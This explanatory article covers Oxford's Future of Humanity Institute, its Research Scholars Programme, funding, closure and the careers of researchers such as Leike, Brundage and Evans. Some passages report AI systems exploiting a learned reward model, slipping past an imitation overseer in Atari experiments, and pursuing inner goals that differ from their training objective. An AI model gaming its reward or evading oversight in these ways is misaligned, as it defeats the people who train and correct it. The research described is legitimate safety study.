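# The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme and the careers of the institute's researchers in AI companies and policy

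## What the Future of Humanity Institute was and why it began to train researchers

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff, who came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields, studied humanity's long-term prospects, including what might end civilisation, what future technology might make possible, and how to reason sensibly about both. In 2018 FHI opened the Research Scholars Programme, which paid early-career researchers a salary for two years and left them largely free to choose their own work. Other FHI staff, including Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Owain Evans, later held prominent posts in AI companies and research groups, and admirers credit the institute with an influence on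 AI far beyond its size.

The institute began as a three-year project. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Most of the inside detail comes from the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg had worked there since January 2006, and he warned that his account would not be unbiased or complete.

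### From human enhancement to AI

In the early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers, and they mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve people's minds and bodies. An EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement ran from 2006 to 2008. Money was tight, and Sandberg recalled that the team sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.

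FHI also developed an interest in existential risks, which are risks that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. Bostrom had written about such risks before FHI existed, and in 2008 he co-edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and FHI held a conference on the subject. By about 2010 the researchers had concluded that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bostrom was by then writing a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*, which was a bestseller in 2014.

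Two lines of work on AI followed. One was AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike explained that if people give a very powerful system an objective that is easy to write down but differs from what they care about, they get what they specified rather than what they wanted. He had worked on one remedy, in which people compare pairs of video clips of a system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict their preferences from these comparisons, and the system is rewarded for behaviour that the second model predicts people will like.

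AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer AI development. FHI's researchers took it up because a technical solution might not be enough. Three of them had modelled a race between AI developers and found that a winner-takes-all contest could push competitors to hurry at the expense of safety. Allan Dafoe set up a governance team in 2017. It became FHI's largest team, then left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

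The thinking behind all this was what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of which present actions most affect the long-term future. One example is an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. It assumes that what matters is the total amount of good in the future, and that humanity could one day settle a vast number of star systems. Every year of delay then wastes an enormous amount of value, which seems to be a reason to hurry. But extinction would lose all of that value and a delay loses only a tiny fraction, so the same premises favour safety over speed. Researchers at FHI called a point that reverses a conclusion in this way a "crucial consideration", and looking for more of them was a large part of the job.

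### Money and people

Between 2005 and 2016, by Sandberg's breakdown, 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from private donors, and 20% from a reinsurance company that wanted research on insurance models. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £1,620,452 to FHI, which was then spending about £1 million a year. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). With reserves, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application.

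People usually quote the second big award, made in 2018, as £13.3 million, but it was for "up to" £13,428,434 over three years. The Oxford Martin School announced in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) that £6 million was committed up front, with further money earmarked for recruitment. The award was still the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Open Philanthropy, which made the grant, lists $12,250,810 as committed on its page *Future of Humanity Institute*. That is roughly 70% of the maximum, and the rest was conditional on successful hiring. One of the largest parts of the award was for an education and training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which became the Research Scholars Programme.

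A large part of this award went unspent. Sandberg blamed the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires and, later, its hiring freezes. He did not say how much was left, so dividing £13.3 million by the number of alumni overstates the cost per head by an unknown amount.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $939,263 for new doctoral positions and £1,298,023 for future research scholars. In 2021 it added $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. These three grants were specifically for bringing in people at the start of their careers. They total about $5.6 million, well over a quarter of the roughly $20 million in grants to FHI that Open Philanthropy lists, not counting the training share of the 2018 award.

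FHI hired more staff as its funding grew. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors.

### The hiring problem

Many people applied whenever FHI advertised a job, but Sandberg wrote that the candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and too little interested in connecting their research with anyone else's. The programme was meant to remedy this by bringing in promising people early and letting them spend two years among researchers who worked across fields.

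The complaint makes sense given what Bostrom wanted. He told Ough that he had looked for "brainpower especially", and then for people willing and able to work where no clear method exists yet. Universities do not reliably select for that willingness and ability. Leike made a similar point about research in general. He told Wiblin and Harris that an undergraduate degree rewards quickly understanding and remembering what others have worked out, whereas a researcher has to be comfortable with what nobody understands.

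Still, this is one insider's recollection, written six years later and without figures on applicants. Two other problems also gave FHI reason to train researchers, though Sandberg named neither as a motive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy worried that FHI's junior researchers got little attention from a senior scientist, and that Bostrom deliberately gave them relatively little guidance. A programme with its own head and advisers could provide more supervision. Oxford's appointment rules were the, second problem. Sandberg complained that FHI could hardly hire senior people from disciplines outside philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic background. The training posts were open to people with no significant research experience, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page. Some of the narrowness that FHI saw in its candidates may therefore have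 come from the appointment rules.

FHI also had an older method of finding out who suited it, which was to hire people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg said that dismissing someone was "basically impossible" within the university, so the institute could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the contract would expire. FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired. Sandberg thought the policy also put off careerists and selected for people who loved the work.

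Sandberg's 30% is a guess, and he did not break it down by type of post. If it is roughly right, FHI did not renew about seven in ten first contracts, so one would expect a long list of alumni working elsewhere for an institute of its size, whether or not it taught them anything. Leaving FHI after two years is also weak evidence about the quality of a person's work.

### Who counted as what

"Worked at FHI" can mean a decade of employment or six weeks one summer. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* lists the main ways to join. The others were as an intern or a research associate.

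| Tie to FHI | What it meant |
|---|---|
| FHI researcher | A salaried research post outside the training programme, with a title such as researcher, research fellow or senior research fellow |
| Research scholar | A salaried two-year training post, for people before a doctorate or for postdoctoral researchers changing field; it had a junior and a senior grade |
| DPhil scholar | A student on an Oxford doctorate (a DPhil) with a scholarship from FHI |
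| Alignment or governance fellow | A visitor working on AI, usually for about three months, sometimes longer in alignment |
| Summer fellow | A member of a group that came for six to eight weeks |
| Intern | A temporary junior placement |
| Academic visitor | A guest of one of the researchers, for anything from a few days to a year |
| Research associate | A person with a formal tie to FHI whose main job was elsewhere, such as the economist Robin Hanson |

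FHI also employed operations staff, some of whom joined in the research.

People moved between these categories. When one group of scholars finished, Chris van Merwijk became a researcher on FHI's AI safety team and Max Daniel became the programme's project manager, according to the institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*. A count of "FHI alumni" that ignores these distinctions will mix people the institute trained with people it hired already trained, and may count some of them twice.

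Leike, Brundage and Evans worked at FHI as researchers, not as research scholars. Evans arrived as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and became a research scientist in 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). By 2023 he was an FHI research associate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), a research centre in Toronto where he was giving a seminar. Brundage lists himself as a research fellow from 2016 to 2018. Leike held a six-month postdoctoral fellowship before he joined the AI company DeepMind, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. In March 2018 he was both a DeepMind employee and an FHI research associate. All three came to FHI before the programme opened, so their careers are not evidence of how it affected its scholars.

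### The freeze and the closure

The programme had only about two years of normal recruitment. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. According to Ough, the hiring freeze began late that year and covered new research scholars as well as staff, though FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception. Funders were still interested, since the $3.1 million grant for early-career programmes came after the freeze had begun, but FHI could not use the money freely.

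Short contracts made the freeze far more damaging than it would have been in a department of permanent staff. The institute shrank without dismissals because it could not replace people who left. Sandberg wrote that FHI lost lead researchers and, above all, junior ones. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, and the governance team left the same year. By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

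FHI's people mostly blamed the Faculty. FHI's closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation". His best-known example is a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In a more serious case, Jan Kulveit, who led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, was offered philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world. Ough reports that the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

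But the same insiders concede that FHI was partly at fault. Sandberg listed among its failures that it had not invested enough in university politics to keep a stable relationship with its Faculty, had made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and had been slow to replace its informal habits with a proper structure as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt described Bostrom as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic group with overlapping interests, belonged to the same Faculty and outlasted FHI, so an institute willing to work within the Faculty's rules could evidently survive. FHI, however, wanted faster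 and more varied hiring than those rules were designed for.

The university has said very little. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was "difficult". Bostrom says it told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

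Some outsiders suspected that the institute closed because of a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996, which became public in January 2023. Bostrom apologised, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked the university whether the affair had anything to do with the closure, it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began about two years before the email surfaced. The university has not publicly explained the freeze, and Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment when Ough asked him for an interview.

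## How the programme chose and trained its scholars, and where they went

FHI recruited research scholars in three rounds. Nine people started in October 2018, from about 150 applicants, and ten more came from roughly 250 applicants in the next round, according to staff comments under *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), a post of scholars' own accounts collected by the programme's project manager. In 2020 FHI advertised about eight more places, to start in spring 2021. FHI called this group its second cohort, but it was the third, as the project manager said, because 19 people had already joined in two separate rounds.

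FHI therefore took about 6% of applicants in the first round and 4% in the second. A few people declined their offers, so the share of applicants who received one was slightly higher.

### Selection

Applicants first chose between two grades. The junior grade was for people with little research experience, typically those who had finished or nearly finished a first degree. The senior grade was for people with a doctorate, or a master's degree and some research experience. FHI preferred technical subjects but did not require them. Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, for example, had Cambridge bachelor's degrees in philosophy and economics, according to *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, a profile on the website of the journal CJLPA.

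Everyone sent a CV, a covering letter and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The Future of Humanity Institute wanted three things in the statement:

- about 250 words of concrete questions that the applicant was curious about, ideally with definite answers that they could imagine finding within months or years
- about 250 words of ideas for projects that might be valuable for the world
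- two worked proposals of about 350 words each, covering why the project would be valuable, how the applicant would go about it, and their biggest concerns about the idea

Scholars did not have to carry out their proposals after joining. In an earlier round, FHI had asked senior applicants to describe three project ideas in 1,200 words and had not asked for a list of questions, so the later application gave more room to curiosity and less to planning.

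People on the longlist then did a trial task while FHI checked their references. In the earlier round, the task was a two-to-four-hour analysis. The last stage was an interview. In 2020, FHI planned to close applications on 14 September and hold interviews from 6 to 8 October.

The selectors looked for people who read papers in several disciplines for fun, habitually thought in numbers about the scale and long-term effects of an action, and started things without waiting for instructions. When a reader asked why otherwise good applications failed, the project manager said that some applicants described the value of their ideas too narrowly and left out the long term, while others sounded overconfident and ignored the obstacles. The selectors evidently used the request for "biggest concerns" to test whether applicants had thought about those obstacles.

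A member of the selection committee estimated from memory that just under half of the successful applicants were strangers to everyone on the committee. About half of the rest had had a single conversation with that member, which leaves roughly a quarter with closer ties. One scholar from the first intake had worked for two years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that overlapped heavily with FHI, yet knew none of the other eight scholars even moderately well and had never heard of four of them.

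That eases concerns about favouritism, but it doesn't show that the scholars came from outside FHI's intellectual circle. The application process favoured applicants who already thought about the long-term future in FHI's way, and someone the committee didn't know could easily have learned to do so from FHI's writing.

### Pay and structure

A senior scholar earned between £32,236 and £36,609 a year on a 24-month contract, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's job description, *Senior Research Scholar*. Two years' pay therefore came to between £64,472 and £73,218. The full cost was higher because an employer also pays pension contributions, national insurance and office costs, and FHI paid for research trips.

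In May 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded £1,298,023 for future scholars, enough to pay 17 to 20 senior scholars for two years if FHI spent it on nothing else. This was generous for a programme that planned to take eight people that year, though FHI's hiring freeze began only months later. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*.

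Scholars had most of their time free for their own projects. By 2020 the programme offered the following support:

| Element | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Project cycles | Four a year, all optional; the scholar spent six weeks on one project under a supervisor |
| Personal adviser | A meeting every fortnight about plans and difficulties |
| Quarterly review | An advisory board, which the scholar picked, went over the past three months |
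| Major project | Three to six months in the second year, with an emphasis on a useful product |
| Group meetings | A weekly check-in and a fortnightly seminar on work in progress |

A scholar who took part in every project cycle would still have spent less than half the year on them. Scholars could also take courses, advise governments, run workshops or set up organisations. FHI welcomed people who planned to go into policy or grant-making, as long as they were willing to do some research. It expected scholars in the office about three days a week, and thought they would gain more from the people around them than from the programme's formal structure.

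### The case for freedom, and how it went wrong

In an online question-and-answer session in September 2020, the programme's director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued that effective altruism needed more people who were good at working out what to do when the possibilities were endless, and that research was only one of many uses for them (Cotton-Barratt 2020, *AMA*). This is the best argument for leaving scholars alone, because people don't learn to choose a direction if a supervisor has already chosen it. FHI told people who already knew what they wanted to work on that a doctorate might suit them better.

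Cotton-Barratt also admitted that he had started with a fairly loose idea. He had been confident that something like this would be valuable, and planned to find out exactly what by trying it. He kept his theory of how the programme would do good largely in his head, although he discussed parts of it with the scholars. He worried that a written version would be cruder than his real judgement and might mislead people, but conceded that it would make mistakes easier for others to notice.

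About 11 of the 19 scholars described their experience for the project manager, who lightly edited their answers and published them while FHI was recruiting. Answers collected this way are likely to favour the programme, so the complaints in them deserve some weight.

The most common complaint was the lack of structure. One scholar had expected to cope well, having written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision. But in mathematics a supervisor had pointed out the theorem to aim for, and the scholar could tell for certain whether a proof worked. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether progress was too slow. Others also said they got little guidance and had to manage themselves.

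Some scholars were isolated too. One of the few philosophers wanted more senior people who knew the subject. A scholar with a different specialism felt the same, and thought this would be common among people who came to FHI hoping to go deep into a narrow field. Another gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in a previous job, because the programme offered little incentive to engage with the world outside FHI. One scholar missed working in a close team towards a common goal.

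Yet several of the same people liked the programme's freedom most of all. One called joining the programme "the best career decision I could have made at the time". Another said it had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with a career or with doing good.

Both reactions make sense if people need more direction at the start than later, as FHI believed. It nevertheless made the project cycles optional throughout and placed the major project in the second year. Making the first two or three cycles compulsory would have given each newcomer a supervisor and a deadline, while restricting their freedom for only 12 to 18 weeks of the two years. It would not have solved the shortage of senior specialists, for which FHI would have needed either different staff or supervisors from elsewhere in Oxford.

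### Summer fellows and doctoral students

FHI also ran a shorter programme, the Summer Research Fellowship, for people ranging from school-leavers to postdoctoral researchers. It gave each fellow a research project and a more experienced mentor. In 2020 FHI took 27 fellows from about 300 applicants, and the six-week programme ran remotely because of the pandemic.

In a survey at the end of the fellowship, the organisers asked fellows how it compared with what they would otherwise have done. The average score was 8.6 on a ten-point scale, and the lowest was 5. Before the summer, the median fellow knew five people with more experience of long-term questions whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and the fellowship added six more. Four fellows became more likely to work on something with long-term implications, and two moved away from research careers.

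Fifteen of the 27 reported some difficulty with their mental health during the six weeks. Four of them said the fellowship had contributed, and two of the four blamed its open-ended work and unclear standards of success, much as the research scholars had. Thirteen fellows said the fellowship had helped with their difficulties, mostly through one-to-one conversations.

The organisers concluded that the summer had clearly done more good than harm but was not clearly an outstanding success. They based this mainly on fellows' opinions straight after the event. They admitted they had made no special effort to draw out criticism, and they did not compare the fellows with applicants who had narrowly missed a place. FHI did not run the fellowship in 2021.

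FHI also offered up to eight scholarships to students starting an Oxford doctorate in 2019–20, with full funding, office space at the institute and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department. Sandberg recalled that the scholarship holders' subjects included law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

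### What the scholars produced

FHI published a selection of scholars' work that it was proud of. Many items had several authors, so the list shows what scholars took part in more than what they achieved alone.

The best-known work is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Chris van Merwijk wrote with Evan Hubinger and three others. Training an AI system amounts to searching through possible models for one that scores well on some objective. The paper considers what happens if the resulting model is itself searching for ways to reach a goal, and that goal differs from the training objective. For example, a system trained on mazes in which the exit is always green might learn to look for the exit, or it might learn to look for green things. Both would score equally well in training and would differ only in a maze with a green object somewhere else.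 The paper gave alignment researchers the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the model's goal match the training objective.

Max Daniel wrote a paper on human extinction with Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg. They split extinction into stages: a catastrophe begins, grows to a global scale, and then kills everyone. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances at each stage, so halving any one halves the total. Working on a neglected stage, such as helping survivors to recover, can therefore be worthwhile even if prevention sounds more important.

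Toby Newberry worked with FHI's Toby Ord on a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Someone using it imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows the result. Delegates for a theory with little support can still win on the issues most important to that theory by conceding others.

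Scholars also did practical work. The largest example was EpidemicForecasting.org, a COVID-19 project that combined epidemic models with human forecasts. Its staff advised several governments, and according to Sandberg it had 10,000 users a day. Scholars contributed to a 19-author paper in *Science* that used data from 41 countries to estimate how much measures such as closing schools and limiting gatherings had reduced transmission. Others advised the Mexican government on its national AI strategy or ran summer schools.

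### The first leavers and some later scholars

Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and eight let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) publish their plans. Nine scholars had started in 2018, so one of the ten probably came from the second intake and left early, which FHI allowed.

| Scholar | First step after the programme |
|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Stayed at FHI as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team, while completing an Oxford DPhil |
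| Chris van Merwijk | Stayed at FHI as a researcher in AI safety |
| Max Daniel | Stayed at FHI as the programme's project manager |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of an Oxford DPhil place in autonomous machines, with funding from a UK research council and DeepMind |
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, with a part-time master's degree |
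| Ozzie Gooen | A $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a new forecasting organisation |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics |

None of the eight is known to have gone straight to an AI company, but two kept their plans private. The closest known link to such a company is DeepMind's contribution to Bajgar's doctorate. Four of the eight (van Merwijk, Prunkl, Bajgar and Acharya) went on to work or study closely connected with AI.

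Five of the eight stayed at Oxford. Asked what failure would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested that scholars might do less than they would have without the programme, perhaps because it fostered a community that was too inward-looking. The scholars' destinations are consistent with that worry, though autumn 2020 was a bad time to move. He pictured great success as a stream of major new projects led by scholars, but only Gooen, of the eight, left to run a new organisation.

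These were plans for the following months, so they are weak evidence of where the eight ended up. More is public about the careers of two later scholars, Lukas Finnveden and Fin Moorhouse. Finnveden became a research fellow at Open Philanthropy and an affiliate of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, according to Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden*. Moorhouse, whose research has included the governance of outer space, went to Longview Philanthropy, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Fin Moorhouse*. He is now a researcher at Forethought and was publishing there in January 2026, as Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* shows. Cotton-Barratt, now a research consultant, also writes for Forethought and published an article with Finnveden in April 2026, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt*. Part of the programme's network therefore continued after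 FHI closed, but two scholars at one organisation are too few to represent the rest.

If the third intake started in spring 2021 as planned, its two-year contracts ended in spring 2023. Either way, the last scholars had left by 16 April 2024, when FHI closed.

### A forty-year plan

Cotton-Barratt was also asked whether the programme was aiming at a horizon of about 5, 15, 40 or 100 years. He chose 40, with 15 as "a significant secondary target". Two years of exploration is a small share of 40 years (5%) but a larger share of 15 (13%), and many scholars needed further training afterwards. Someone who joined in 2018 and then took a four-year doctorate would have finished in 2024.

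AI has advanced much faster than a 40-year plan allowed for. OpenAI released ChatGPT just over two years after Cotton-Barratt answered. In March 2025 Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, about the possibility that AI will speed up research enough to fit decades of progress into a few years. A month later Finnveden co-wrote an article on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

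With hindsight, the programme should have put more weight on experience and immediately useful skills, because its scholars would matter soon. But the freedom that made the programme hard for some scholars also limited the damage from a wrong forecast. FHI did not assign topics, so in 2020 Finnveden could study how well larger versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, would probably perform.

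## Where FHI's researchers went in AI companies, governments and new institutes

FHI's researchers joined AI companies earlier than its research scholars did, and in more senior posts. The table traces the careers of five of these researchers and of a former administrator who helped start a similar institute at Cambridge. A year in brackets in the last column is the last year the person is known to have held the post.

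| Person | Post at FHI | Main work there | Where they went | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral fellow for six months in 2016, later a research associate | None of the work he is known for | DeepMind; OpenAI from 2021; Anthropic from May 2024 | Co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team (2025) |
| Miles Brundage | Research fellow, 2016 to 2018 | Report on malicious uses of AI | OpenAI, 2018 to 2024 | Executive director of AVERI, an auditing think tank (2026) |
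| Owain Evans | Postdoctoral researcher from 2015, research scientist from 2017, research associate by 2023 | Human oversight of learning systems; survey of AI experts; truthfulness in language models | Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley | Head of Truthful AI (2026) |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of the governance team, 2017 to 2021 | Research agenda for AI governance | DeepMind | Head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind (2025) |
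| Jade Leung | Member of the governance team from 2017 | Proposal for sharing AI profits | OpenAI, then the UK government | Chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister (2025) |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | Running the institute | Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2012 | Researcher at Cambridge (2025) |

### Jan Leike

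Leike came to FHI from the Australian National University, where he had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. He does not mention his FHI fellowship in the career summary on his website. The publications he lists there range from his 2016 thesis to papers he wrote at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The earliest of those papers is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Paul Christiano, Leike and four others wrote as a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. It introduced the method of training a system on people's choices between pairs of video clips. The team used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise.

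Leike told Wiblin and Harris that it failed when people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning. The robot's behaviour drifted away from anything people had judged. The model that predicted their preferences kept giving confident scores that were now wrong, and the robot learned strange movements that scored well.

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, according to Wikipedia, and worked on the same approach for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Leike and colleagues asked people to write good answers and to rank the model's attempts. They used the rankings as the earlier team had used choices between clips. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

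This method relies on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do when a system knows far more than they do. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on that problem, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

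In one of the team's experiments, a weak model labelled examples and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The strong model usually did better than the weak one, but not as well as it would have with correct labels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the co-authors, had been an FHI intern, according to Sandberg.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing on X that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued with the same plan. He describes his team there as studying how to align an automated alignment researcher.

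Leike's current title is unclear, because Fortune (2026) described Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead in September. Hubinger wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisation with the FHI research scholar Chris van Merwijk. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people.

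Leike stayed in touch with FHI after he left. Sandberg has a photograph of him at an AI safety discussion there in January 2018, when Leike was already working at DeepMind. In 2021 Leike published a paper with Dafoe and the research scholar Carina Prunkl about requiring AI researchers to describe the wider effects of their work.

### Miles Brundage

Brundage worked at FHI while he was a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and finished his doctorate in 2019, after moving to OpenAI. His main work at FHI was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which came out of a workshop the institute held in 2017. The subject was unusual for FHI, whose researchers mostly worried about AI systems causing harm that no one intended.

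Brundage led the report with Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre. Their 24 co-authors included Evans, Dafoe and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as well as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" looked about five years ahead and argued that AI would make many attacks easier by doing work that had needed skilled people. For example, a fraudster has to spend time researching a victim to write them a convincing email. If software does the research and the writing, the fraudster can target thousands of people with the same care. AI would also make some new attacks possible, such as using a swarm of drones that no human team could steer, and AI systems would themselves become targets. Attackers would be harder to identify because they could work farther from their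 victims.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that governments work closely with technical researchers and that researchers think about misuse before publishing. The second recommendation was difficult because open publication helps defenders as well as attackers. The paper suggested borrowing from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately before they tell the public. It did not settle how much AI research should stay private. A year later OpenAI, where Brundage and Clark both worked, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of concerns about misuse.

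Brundage spent a little over six years at OpenAI. He joined its policy team as a researcher, later ran its policy research, and finally advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on the company's first few system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results.

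Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he argued for regulation, and he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI should do.

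Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. But he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he still advised most people with the chance to work there to take it. His departure was much friendlier than Leike's five months earlier, though OpenAI broke up his team too and divided its members among other groups.

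In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he announced in January 2026. It campaigns for independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Brundage told Kahn that nobody forces these companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

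*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 other researchers, sets out what such an audit would involve. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security and the systems it uses only internally, as well as the models it sells. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

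An auditor needs to see secret information that a company will not want leaked. BenchRisk, a tool built by Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor, might help. It scores how reliable a test of an AI system is, so an auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish a judgement of their quality without publishing the tests. Finding auditors is harder, because few people know enough about both AI and governance, and AI companies can offer them a lot of money. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also worried that demand for audits could grow too fast, and that auditors would do poor work to meet deadlines.

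AVERI does not plan to become an auditing firm, although it is preparing some pilot audits. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest funder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies have offered it free use of their models. This is a small conflict of interest for an institute that wants companies to face independent scrutiny, and it would grow if AVERI did much auditing itself.

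### Owain Evans

Evans stayed at FHI much longer than Leike or Brundage, and his present work traces back to what he did there. He began with human oversight of systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is catastrophic.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Evans and two others had a person watch a system learn to play Atari games and block its disastrous moves. A second model learned to imitate the person's decisions, then took over. It prevented every disaster when disasters were easy to recognise. In a harder game it only made them rarer, because the system found situations in which the second model failed to recognise the danger. The researchers also estimated that the method would take far too much human labour in more complicated settings.

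Evans and Dafoe also worked with Katja Grace and two others on a survey of AI researchers, published in 2017, which became one of FHI's most cited works. The 352 respondents, about a fifth of those asked, had all presented papers at one of two leading conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

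The forecast depended heavily on the survey's wording. It was 45 years for automating every task but about 120 for automating every occupation, though the two events ought to be close together. Sandberg concluded from FHI's surveys that experts agree on little and that there is good reason to doubt their dates, but that knowing what they believe is still useful. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task was 2047, compared with about 2061 in the first survey.

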